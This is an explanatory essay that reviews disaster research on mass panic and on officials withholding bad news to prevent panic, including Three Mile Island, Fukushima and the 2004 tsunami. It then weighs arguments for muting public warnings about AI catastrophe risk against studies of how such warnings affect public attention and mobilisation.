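# Mass panic in disasters and the case for withholding alarming AI-risk information

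## What is mass panic, and how often do disaster researchers find it?

Mass panic is the popular idea that frightened crowds lose self-control and harm themselves or others. The idea matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), in which some people warn the public that AI could cause a catastrophe and others want them to soften the warnings or keep quiet because the warnings frighten people. Since the 1950s, disaster researchers have studied how frightened people behave, mostly in fires, floods, earthquakes and other sudden emergencies.

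### Fear, panic flight and mass panic

The word "panic" can refer to a feeling or to a behaviour. The feeling is fear, and disaster researchers do not dispute that most people in serious danger have it. The behaviour is panic flight, in which people run from a danger and drop ordinary social rules to save themselves. In *The Sociology of Panic*, the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (2001) gives the example of parents who abandon their young children to escape. Mass panic is a looser notion that combines the feeling with the behaviour and usually adds that both spread through a crowd. Officials, journalists and film-makers often expect it. Disaster research contradicts the panic myth, which is the belief that mass panic is the normal response to danger.

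In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) objects that even the Oxford English Dictionary ties excessive fear to "injudicious efforts" to reach safety, as if such fear had to lead to such efforts. Survivors often speak of panic too. A construction worker who escaped from the North Tower of the World Trade Center in 2001 recalled "a mass panic" in the stairwell. Clarke thinks that people who use the word this way are usually reporting how afraid they felt. One passenger on American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999, told investigators that "panic set in". He then said that he and several other men had tried to widen a hole in the fuselage, and that he had let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him.

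### Quarantelli's change of mind

Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has run field studies of disasters since 1963. In 1954, he treated panic as a real phenomenon that sociologists should define and explain. He described it as an acute fear reaction in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for reason or for their ties to others. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* that Quarantelli refined this description in 1975, calling such flight nonsocial but not antisocial. People who flee this way ignore those around them without meaning them harm, and they stop once they believe they are out of danger.

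By 1993, Quarantelli could draw on more than 535 of the Center's field studies. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, published that year, he wrote that panic was extremely rare, perhaps nonexistent, in disasters that strike whole communities, and that planners could ignore it. In 2001 he asked whether the term still had any scientific use, since other concepts might describe the same behaviour better. In a letter to Clarke from about the same time, he said he no longer thought panic should count as a social science concept. He still included panic flight among the mistaken beliefs he discussed in *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008).

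Quarantelli made separate claims about how often panic flight occurs and whether researchers should keep the concept. Panic flight could be rare and still be a useful concept, as many rare diseases are. Dropping the concept also makes the claim about frequency harder to test, because researchers can't count instances of something they haven't defined.

### Fires, crushes and evacuations

Some of the evidence predates the Center. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which began in 1944, found little chaos in the bombed cities of Germany and Japan, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. In the 1950s, a University of Chicago researcher named Fritz inventoried 144 studies of peacetime disasters. He concluded, according to Scientific American, that people in disasters come together and give one another strength.

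Quarantelli made the broadest statement in a letter to Clarke, writing that he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of anything that could be called panic in a research programme of nearly 700 field studies. This is an expert's recollection, not a tally. Clarke concedes that there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare without a full survey of disasters. The claim that it is rare therefore depends heavily on detailed studies of single events.

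The sociologist Norris Johnson studied the May 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, which killed 165 people. By Clarke's account, guests in the club's Cabaret Room lined up calmly at two side exits after staff told them to leave, and some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables only when smoke and fire entered the room. According to Aguirre, Johnson and his co-author Feinberg worked with figures of 1,215 people in the room, of whom 164 died. Most guests stayed orderly even at the end, and helping was more common than aggression.

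*Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) gives other reasons why so many people died. The room held three times as many people as its exits could handle. Its occupants were the last in the building to hear of the fire, and comedians on stage continued their act after the announcement. Clarke concludes that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

Johnson also examined the crush outside Cincinnati's Riverfront Coliseum in December 1979, where 11 people died before a concert by The Who. About 8,000 people were waiting, and some 25 fell after the doors opened. In *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, Johnson (1987) analysed transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and with police who had been on duty, and found no stampede for the doors, although the press had described one. People tried to help one another, and most of the competition came from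 people struggling to get out of the crush, not into the hall. Clarke adds that some of them formed a human cordon around the fallen, but people further back, who did not know what had happened, kept pushing.

In the much larger evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, almost everyone below the floors that the aircraft struck survived, which Clarke attributes in large part to the way people left. Aguirre cites a content analysis of survivors' first-person accounts in newspapers, which described people on the stairs moving in single file, not cutting in line, and passing information and supplies up and down. Television showed crowds running from the falling towers, but this was not an excessive reaction to the danger.

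A rough count exists for building fires. P. G. Wood collected interviews and questionnaires from more than 2,000 people who had been in 952 fires. According to Auf der Heide, about 5% had done something that increased their own risk, and Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour. But slightly more than half of the fires were in houses, where crowds are rare.

### Two broadcasts

Two radio programmes let researchers study how people react to frightening news when no danger is visible. In October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast "The War of the Worlds", a drama about a Martian invasion presented as a newscast, and newspapers reported that large numbers of Americans had fled. The psychologist Hadley Cantril published a study of the audience in 1940. In his criticism of that study, Quarantelli says that only 12% of listeners believed the story at all.

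Cantril's own figure is much higher. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, reports that 28% of an audience of 6 to 12 million believed the story, and that 70% of these believers were excited or afraid. About a fifth of the audience was therefore alarmed, which is more than the 12% Quarantelli gives for everyone who believed the story. Quarantelli does not explain where his figure comes from, so Cantril's is safer to use.

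Neither number measures how many listeners fled. Cantril's team did not estimate this, and Quarantelli points out that the book's stories of flight came from press reports, not the survey. Mawson says that the great majority of frightened listeners contacted relatives and friends instead. The broadcast probably frightened more than a million people, but it is not known whether more than a handful of them fled.

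The Swedish case is better documented. A radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear power plant, with radioactive clouds drifting over southern Sweden, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. The media researcher Rosengren and two colleagues then surveyed a representative sample of the population by telephone (1,089 respondents) and interviewed police and other authorities. Fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast. Quarantelli puts the share who did anything in response at under 1% (Mawson says about 1%). Most of those had phoned or visited family or neighbours, and nobody in the sample had fled.

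This is strong evidence against the press reports, but weaker evidence about what people do when they believe such a story, because at most about a hundred of the respondents can have believed this one. If one believer in a hundred would flee, a group of that size could easily include nobody who fled.

### Why people keep to social rules

Clarke argues that panic is rare because the rules of ordinary life continue to apply in a disaster. People normally help whoever is next to them, and they keep doing so when a building is on fire. "People die the same way they live," he writes, among friends, relatives and colleagues.

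Mawson's psychological explanation is that people in danger seek familiar people and places, even when this means staying near the threat or moving towards it, and that the company of someone familiar calms them. During the bombing of London in the Second World War, children who stayed with a parent showed little distress even amid very violent scenes, while serious disturbance appeared among children who were apart from their parents during the raids.

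Drury, Cocking and Reicher, in *Everyone for themselves*, argue instead that facing the same threat leads people to think of themselves as one group, so that even strangers begin to look after each other. They interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, and the accounts broadly supported the idea.

The two theories predict different behaviour among strangers. Mawson expects people to flee more readily when they are among strangers. He notes that visitors tend to be the ones who leave a disaster area, and that newly assembled military units panic more often than established ones. Under the other theory, shared danger creates a group, so strangers should stick together too, as they did on Flight 1420. Both patterns occur, so each theory probably explains part of the behaviour.

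Staying loyal to companions can also be deadly. At the Supper Club, members of larger groups were more likely to die (the correlation was 0.79). Aguirre and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, where 100 of the 465 people in the building died. The death rate was lowest among people who had come alone and highest among groups of four or more. Aguirre suggests that members of large groups probably searched for each other first and so reached the exits late.

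### When panic flight does occur

Auf der Heide lists four conditions that must usually hold at the same time:

- a person perceives an immediate threat of entrapment in a confined space;
- escape routes appear to be closing rapidly;
- flight seems to be the only way to survive;
- nobody is available to help.

People panic only when they have some hope of escape. Those in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine tend not to panic, because there is nowhere to run. Quarantelli listed similar conditions for panic, and he thought a nightclub or hotel fire far more likely to meet them than an earthquake or flood affecting a whole town. Even then, he expected panic flight to involve few people and to end quickly.

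The conditions indicate where panic flight is possible, but they are a poor way to predict it. Mawson cites a study in which only 12% to 25% of adults fled on hearing that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent. Most of the others moved about aimlessly, which is not panic flight but is not sensible either. Soldiers, however, have sometimes run when their escape routes were wide open.

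One clear counter-example is the reaction to a bomb that exploded in a crowded room at the Tower of London in July 1974. A social scientist, D. D. Smith, happened to be there. By Aguirre's account, Smith reported that 20 of the 80 people present acted in panic, a substantial share, and that another 20 acted in a confused way. Smith's report carries some extra weight because he saw the reaction himself, while most of these studies rely on what survivors said later.

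### How well the finding holds up

Quarantelli's nearly 700 field studies came from a programme on natural and technological disasters, in which he says the conditions for panic flight are seldom present. The studies are therefore better evidence that panic is rare in floods and earthquakes than that it is rare in crowded rooms with too few exits.

Most of the field research is also American, and Auf der Heide warns against applying it to countries with different societies and economies. The Swedish survey and Aguirre's preliminary study of videos from the 2017 Mexico City earthquake add a little evidence from elsewhere, but this is still limited support for claims about the whole world. In the Mexico City videos, three or four people out of hundreds were screaming or crying uncontrollably.

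Survivors may also flatter themselves. Those who escaped the Station fire said that they had not panicked but that people around them had. However, the state's chief medical officer told Aguirre's team that the bodies showed none of the marks of blows that one would expect if people had fought each other for the exits.

The hardest problem is defining mass panic. *The Utility of a Panic Model on Simulating Crowd Disasters* (Ma, Wang and Larrañaga, 2011) defines individual panic as "disorganization due to fear" and mass panic as disorderly flight that ends in disaster. Using these definitions, it finds panic in all major crowd disasters, including 48 stampedes in Chinese schools between 2000 and 2010. But because the definition of mass panic includes a disastrous result, a deadly crush qualifies almost automatically. A sample of only stampedes also cannot show how often emergencies turn into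 stampedes. And more than 55% of the school cases began when all the pupils started to move at once, nearly always in a stairwell, which can happen without fear.

Ma and colleagues reasonably argue that if researchers accept as rational anything that made sense to the person doing it, they will never find panic, whatever people do. They also complain that writers cite the calm early minutes of the Supper Club fire and leave out the struggle near the exits at the end. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, explains such struggles as unregulated competition. When social order breaks down, he argues, people turn aggressive and selfish because they see their situation differently, not because they have become irrational. He may be right about their state of mind, but if panic flight means dropping social rules to save oneself, some of what he describes would still count.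 It is safer to call panic flight uncommon and usually brief than to call it a myth.

"Panic" also has meanings that none of this research addresses. Aguirre distinguishes five:

| Sense of "panic" | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Panic attack | A short period of intense fear in one person, with symptoms such as a racing heart | About 1.7% of Americans in a given year |
| Mass hysteria | Physical symptoms that spread through a group without a clear medical cause | The laughter epidemic in Tanganyika in 1962 |
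| Panic flight | A group's flight from a real or imagined danger | Military routs |
| Moral panic | Widespread alarm about a supposed threat to society, out of proportion to the evidence, that leads to demands for action | Campaigns against migrants at the southern US border |
| Society-wide anxiety | Lasting insecurity and distrust about dangers that people feel unable to control | The European scare over mad cow disease |

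The disaster evidence covers panic flight, which Aguirre guesses makes up 5% or less of the research literature on panic. Clarke insists that panic as popularly imagined is rare, but accepts that moral panics over witches, drugs and sex have happened. An orderly evacuation of a burning building is not evidence of how a society behaves during months of alarming news. Whether the finding that panic is rare extends beyond sudden disasters is a separate question.

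## What happens when officials withhold bad news to prevent panic?

Panic flight is uncommon, but officials often expect it, and some have kept bad news from the public to prevent it. Clarke and Chess (2008) point out in *Elites and Panic* that people nearly always accuse the general public of panic and seldom ask how people in authority are involved. They propose that elites can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, all of which are now called elite panic.

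John Koskinen led the US government's preparations for the Y2K computer bug. As the end of 1999 approached, he came to worry more about the public overreacting than about machines failing, according to Clarke. Police in Ghana created the conditions for panic in 2001, when they fired tear gas into a football crowd of about 30,000 in a stadium with locked exits, and 130 people died. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters, partly because of exaggerated stories of violence. Writers often stretch the word "panic" when they call this elites panicking, because a bad decision based on rumours is not panic flight. Clarke objects when people use the word this loosely about crowds.

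Clarke and Chess also draw on their own research into the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and politicians. In New York, according to the Center for Health Security (2022), seven people caught the skin form of the disease and survived, and one person died after inhaling spores. Doctors prescribed 60 days of antibiotics to more than 2,200 people who had been exposed. People could therefore protect themselves, but they needed information to do so. Metro Times reported that doctors across the country were complaining that the Centers for Disease Control had given them little guidance on detecting and treating anthrax.

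Clarke took Washington's reticence as a sign that leaders expected irrational panic. But there was also a criminal investigation, and Tara O'Toole of Johns Hopkins University conceded that secrecy is normal in those. She still wanted more openness, and argued in The Nation's *Anthrax Anxiety* that people do better with more information, even when it is disturbing. In the same remarks she said that the public was panicking, so she criticized the silence but shared the belief that Clarke blames for it.

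Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Their examples can establish that elite panic happens, but not how common it is.

### Three Mile Island

On Wednesday 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. That day the control room's instruments recorded a sudden spike in pressure, evidence that the accident was much more serious than most people outside the plant thought. The station manager, who was in charge of the control room, was then about to leave to brief the state's lieutenant governor. Senior officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not learn of the spike or its significance until Friday morning. Investigators later asked whether the plant's staff had withheld this information on purpose, and heard partly inconsistent testimony.

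According to Clarke, the utility's representatives kept the seriousness of the Three Mile Island accident from the public, and even from government officials, to "ease the level of panic and concern". The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the public's right to information had been badly served, but it found no systematic cover-up and put part of the blame on how the press had reported what it heard. Meyers (1981), in *Reporting Of Information Concerning The Accident At Three Mile Island*, examined the question again for a House of Representatives committee, and the advocacy group Fairewinds cites this work as proof that the NRC and the industry covered up the accident. The commission's finding is consistent with a less deliberate explanation, that people played down facts they only half understood.

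Little radiation escaped, so the two-day delay probably harmed no one's health. The evidence of lost trust is anecdotal. In 1980 the NRC quoted the mayor of nearby Middletown, who wanted independent radiation monitoring by "someone in there to tell us the truth".

### Fukushima

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 are a better-documented case. The usual account, that officials hid a radiation forecast because they feared panic, is only partly right.

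The forecasts came from SPEEDI, a computer system that predicts how radioactive material will spread through the air. SPEEDI needed data on how much material was escaping from the reactors, but the earthquake had cut off the power and the data lines. From the afternoon of 11 March, its operators instead assumed a constant release of one unit of radioactivity an hour. The hourly maps showed which way the material would drift, but not how large a dose anyone would receive. Government agencies also ordered forecasts based on other assumed releases.

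The Japanese government's Investigation Committee traced what happened to the forecasts in a chapter of its interim report, *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011):

| Who | What they had | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's radiation monitoring centre | Hourly forecasts, emailed once at about 23:00 on 11 March | Used them to plan its measurements |
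| The nuclear regulator | 45 forecasts of its own, 11–15 March | Sent the first to the prime minister's office, with a note that it was unreliable |
| Cabinet Secretariat staff | The regulator's first forecast, before dawn on 12 March | Treated it as background and did not tell the prime minister |
| The Nuclear Safety Commission | One forecast of its own, 12 March | Kept it for internal discussion |
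| The science ministry | 38 forecasts of its own, 12–16 March | Gave some of them to the regulator and the commission |

On 15 March the wind blew inland. Many residents of Minamisoma left for Iitate and Kawamata, and the town of Namie sent its people to Nihonmatsu. The committee judged in its final report (2012) that those who set out at around 15:00 had probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material.

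Inquiries into the Fukushima accident disagreed about whether the SPEEDI forecasts could have guided the evacuation. According to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), which compares four inquiries, the Japanese parliament's inquiry thought the forecasts were too inaccurate without data from the reactors, while the government's committee and a private inquiry thought they could have been used. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared the forecasts with radiation measurements and found that on 15 March they had the direction roughly right, with timing errors of two or three hours. By 06:51 that morning, the regulator's emergency centre had a forecast of contamination to the northwest, and contamination reached that area in the evening. This supports the view that the forecasts were usable that day, although Chino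 also found that they failed in near-calm weather on the mornings of 12 and 13 March.

According to the committee, most of the agencies that received the hourly maps in the first few days thought them useless because they gave no real doses, and it did not occur to anyone to publish them.

The motive is harder to establish from 15 March, when reporters pressed the science ministry to release the forecasts. At a meeting, the ministry's leaders looked at a simulation in which all the radioactive material escaped at once and drifted over the Tohoku region. The committee wrote in its interim report that people at the meeting had thought publication could cause "unnecessary confusion", but withdrew the passage after others who were there denied this. But The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) described a 19 March internal memo according to which the minister and other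 senior officials had decided to withhold the forecasts. A ministry official called the memo inaccurate. Kan Suzuki, the vice minister at the time, said that releasing a worst-case estimate could have panicked the public.

In mid-April the agencies almost agreed to withhold any forecast based on guesses about the release, arguing that it would confuse people. The chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, overruled them on 25 April, and they had put all the forecasts online by 3 May. The New York Times' *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* gave different motives, such as avoiding costly evacuations and shielding the nuclear industry from questions.

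Some evidence, mainly Suzuki's remark and the disputed memo, suggests that fear of panic was a reason for the later secrecy. It does not explain the silence before 15 March well, because the agencies did not think the forecasts were any good then.

Fear of panic better explains a second secret, a 15-page report the prime minister received on 25 March about what would happen if the plant went completely out of control. The authorities might have had to evacuate everyone within 250 kilometres, an area that included greater Tokyo and its 35 million people. A senior official later said the content was so shocking that the government decided to treat the report as if it had never existed. GBH's *A Year On, Japan Is Still Looking for the Road Ahead* (2012) reported the private inquiry's conclusion that the government had not told the public how close the country came to a far deadlier disaster.

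### Lost time

The clearest evidence that withholding a warning can kill people comes from the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. The risk-communication consultants Lanard and Sandman (2005), in *Tsunami Risk Communication*, quote a Financial Times report on Thailand's meteorological department. Its staff knew of a powerful earthquake near Sumatra about an hour before the first waves arrived and discussed whether it might disturb the sea, but they issued no warning. A seismologist there said that if the department warned of a possible tsunami, "people will panic very much". The department also worried that a false alarm would damage tourism.

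An hour was enough time to walk uphill. On one beach, a ten-year-old girl told her mother she had a feeling a tsunami was coming, and her mother and the hotel staff got the other tourists to higher ground. Nobody can know how many people an official warning would have reached, but issuing one could hardly have led to a worse outcome than giving no warning.

The harm to health at Fukushima was smaller than the evacuees' story suggests. In late March officials checked children's thyroid glands in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate, where the SPEEDI radiation model had indicated high doses, and found none above the screening level. Residents had still lost the chance to choose a safer route. Fear of alarming people had also done harm long before the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* reports the private inquiry's finding that the authorities had avoided evacuation drills because these might create "apprehension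 among citizens" and make it harder to find towns willing to host reactors.

When COVID-19 reached New York in early 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio urged residents to "go about their lives" and later said that he had wanted to avoid panic. Delay is dangerous in an epidemic because each infected person can infect others. His advice may well have led to more deaths, but it is hard to separate its effect from everything else that happened that spring.

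### Lost trust

The evidence that withholding bad news destroys trust is plentiful but weaker. During the Fukushima accident, Edano said seven times, in these or similar words, that radiation would have "no immediate effect" on health. Sekiya (2026), in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, considers this an accurate description of what was known, but says people came to hear it as a hint that the effects would appear later. Sekiya adds that it probably prolonged their anxiety. On 25 March 2011, one of the prefecture's radiation advisers gave a reassuring lecture in the village of Iitate. A few weeks later, the government designated the whole village for evacuation.

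But trust would have fallen anyway, because a plant that experts had repeatedly called safe had just exploded. Scientists were also insulting one another on Twitter, and one government adviser publicly resigned over the radiation limit for schoolyards. Sekiya counts all of this among the causes of the distrust. No study of Fukushima can compare what happened with what would have happened if officials had published everything at once.

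Clarke's example of the US Army has a similar weakness. While destroying its old chemical weapons, the Army said none of the chemicals could escape. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and each time the Army said nearby communities had not been in danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Clarke's fear that these people would therefore disbelieve a warning about a serious leak is plausible, but it is a prediction.

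In one case, though, people promptly obeyed a government that had just failed to warn them. The 2004 tsunami struck southern India without any official warning. Three days later, the Indian government announced that another might be coming, and tens of thousands of people fled inland. They might have reacted differently if they had thought the earlier silence was deliberate.

### The risks of warning people

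Warnings can also cause harm. The wave that the Indian government warned of never came, and the evacuation brought jostling and a few traffic accidents. Evacuations can do much worse harm. Dozens of frail patients died after the authorities moved them out of hospitals and nursing homes near Fukushima Daiichi. People may also leave without being asked. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to go, but well over 100,000 people left. *Alert to Congress* covers a US government report which found that people living outside the official ten-mile evacuation zone around a nuclear plant might be frightened enough to flee. According to the article's headline, this could bog down an evacuation, which would be a serious problem even if every driver behaved sensibly.

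The unpublished report of 25 March 2011 is the best example for those who favour discretion. If the government had told Tokyo's residents that they might have to evacuate, a premature exodus could have killed people, and the worst case did not happen. Withholding the report may have done no physical harm. Such cases are harder to find than failures because secrecy that hurts nobody seldom leads to an inquiry, so a list of disasters made worse by silence cannot show how often silence does harm.

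The fear that false alarms will teach people to ignore real ones has less support. The Partnership for Public Warning (PPW), drawing on more than 60 years of US research, called it a myth that false warnings greatly reduce people's willingness to heed later ones. Lanard and Sandman accept that false alarms cause some "warning fatigue", but say that people recover quickly. Tourists still go to Hawaii and Florida, where unnecessary tsunami and hurricane warnings are a familiar nuisance. Both favour more warning, but neither claims that false alarms are harmless.

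### Sandman's advice

Lanard and Sandman call officials' fear of public panic "panic panic". They say it leads to cover-ups, false reassurance, overconfidence and a pretence that experts agree, all of which damage officials' credibility just when they need it. They recommend that officials warn people before they are certain, admit the uncertainty, and tell people what to do. Their model tsunami warning begins, "A really huge wave might be coming. Head for higher ground now." They would then tell people to stay there for several hours, until officials know the danger is over. Maps, marked escape routes and hotel brochures would make such a warning more effective, but Lanard and Sandman would not delay warnings until these are ready.

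They also want people to judge a warning by what officials knew at the time. Tourists who fled on a child's hunch became a heart-warming news story because the wave came. Three days later, Indian villagers fled on their government's advice, and when no wave came, newspapers called it panic.

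## Who wants AI-risk warnings muted, and are they worried about panic?

The case for keeping quiet about AI risk to prevent panic has four steps:

1. A public warning that AI could cause a catastrophe makes people afraid.
2. Fear makes people lose self-control.
3. The damage they then do outweighs the benefit of knowing about the risk.
4. People who know about the risk should therefore withhold the warning.

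Disaster research contradicts only the claim that fear makes people lose self-control. Disaster researchers agree that danger frightens people, and their studies do not measure how much the public benefits from knowing about AI risk. Someone who wants less alarm can drop the word "panic" and make the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that fear leads some people to do harmful things, such as emptying their accounts at a sound bank. The argument then depends on whether that harm outweighs the benefit of informing the public.

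One way to compare a warning's harm with its benefit is to multiply the share of people who overreact by the average cost of an overreaction, and the share who do something useful by the average benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people hear a warning. If 1% overreact at a cost of $200 each, the damage is $2 million. If 5% do something useful worth $100 each, the benefit is $5 million, and the warning is worth giving. But if fewer than 2% do anything useful, the damage exceeds the benefit, even though overreaction is just as rare. Showing that few people panic is therefore not enough to justify a warning.

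Real cases are more complicated. One violent attack could do more harm than thousands of wasted shopping trips, so an average can mislead. Political action may achieve nothing until enough people join in, and then achieve a great deal. Softer wording could also change both shares, so softening a warning is another option besides withholding it.

Of the arguments people make for muting AI warnings, only the prediction of social havoc is close to the panic argument. The others don't depend on people panicking.

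### Social havoc

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. A 2022 post on the movement's online forum, *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, reported a rough consensus among them that speaking bluntly about AI risk in public "would cause social havoc". According to the post, they feared that the stock market might collapse if investors thought little time was left, that people might break laws and moral codes because nothing would matter any more, and that modern Luddites might organize against the machines. The consensus was one member's impression from experience, not a survey finding. The post also argued that silence keeps out people who would help solve the problem if they knew about it.

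None of these harms is panic flight. A market can crash even when every investor is selling for sensible reasons, so studies of how people behave in burning buildings are weak evidence against a predicted crash. A movement against AI might not be a harm, since some people who warn about AI risk hope to start one.

A partial test came in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement on extinction risk that drew worldwide press coverage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that public searches for "AI extinction" still stayed extremely low. No havoc followed, but as with the Swedish radio hoax, this may only be because few people believed the warning.

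People who favour blunt warnings accept that a frightened public would do some foolish things, such as hoarding supplies or marching for badly designed laws. They think this would do little harm compared with people doing nothing about a deadly threat because nobody had told them about it. They also question whether anyone has the right to hide a danger from the people it threatens to spare their feelings.

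This reply is persuasive if people can do something useful with the warning. In an epidemic, they can stay at home. It is less obvious what a frightened person should do about AI, and without an answer, warning people could do little good. The example of climate change is somewhat reassuring, because much of the public has learned about it without social collapse. But it also became a partisan issue in the United States, and some people fear that publicity would make AI one too.

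### Jensen Huang's objections

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. In September 2026, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and said that "scaring people is unnecessary". He accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate and said companies should put engineers to work on it.

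Huang disputes whether the warnings are true, unlike officials who withhold bad news that they believe or think may well be right. If he is right about the risk, people should stop giving the warnings because they are false, whether or not anyone panics. His complaint about fear is much weaker if he is wrong. Research on crowds cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about AI.

He suspects the people giving the warnings of ulterior motives. The same suspicion applies to him, because Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI development. Neither suspicion is evidence about the size of the risk.

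A few days later, the podcast host Ezra Klein asked Huang about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that the number was not grounded in science. Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" the month before (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang is right that nobody can calculate the figure, but that uncertainty also counts against his own estimate of 0%.

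Huang's other complaint is that the predictions could harm individuals. He called them "hurtful" and said they could scare young people away from college by making them fear that AI will leave them without job prospects. This could happen even if the predictions were true. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which 60% of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. But worried students may still enrol, and the survey did not measure whether anyone stayed away. Because the fear Huang describes comes from forecasts about jobs, muting warnings about extinction would do little to relieve it. If the job forecasts are accurate, students need them to choose a course.

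### Distraction from present harms

In 2023, the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival, as unconstructive. The critics worry that the public has only so much attention, and that talk of extinction distracts from biased algorithms, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Some add that this distraction suits technology companies.

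*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, on whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Participants in Studies 1 and 3 were American, and those in Study 2 were half American and half British. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

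If the critics are right, the extinction headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. They mostly did not:

| What participants rated | Effect of extinction headlines when first tested | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
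| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so many that some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects on existential harms and the +0.18 effect remained statistically significant. The only drop, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group of that study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

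The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make ordinary readers care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. They also leave out legislators, editors and research funders, who have to choose what to spend time and money on. Extinction warnings are more likely to crowd out other concerns among these groups than among ordinary readers.

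### Warning too early

Some people who take AI risk seriously fear that early warnings will make later ones less credible. If prominent scientists warn of extinction, politicians stake their reputations on the issue, and ten years pass without a catastrophe, people may remember the warning as a false alarm just as AI becomes dangerous enough to justify it.

Something like this is already happening. Huang told Klein that the "track record" of those who predict doom was "literally horrible". Anyone who predicts doom by a particular year could face worse criticism if that year passes without it.

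The usual answer is that AI will keep doing new and unsettling things in the meantime, so the public is unlikely to dismiss the whole subject. This is only partly reassuring, because people may grow used to a technology that helps them every day and conclude that the pessimists were wrong. The people who raise the problem want those who give warnings to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, not to stay silent. This is close to Lanard and Sandman's advice to officials.

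Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, has a related worry about popular campaigns. He says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the cause's best assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public preference for regulating AI, and that a badly run mass movement could ruin both. Proposals that attract mass support, such as a ban on new data centres, may also be poor policy. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups will shape the laws. Both arguments concern political strategy, and neither depends on the public panicking.

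### Failing to mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want the public to demand regulation. But they think talking about extinction leaves most people unmoved, which is the opposite of the complaint that it would cause social havoc. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

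To find out what works better, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first overall, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

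This method ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could lose to one about jobs and still persuade many people to act. The test also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they then signed a petition or called a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the problem with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

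*The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the theory. It showed viewers the destruction of their own society, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public. They explain that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a frightening message can work when people can picture the danger.

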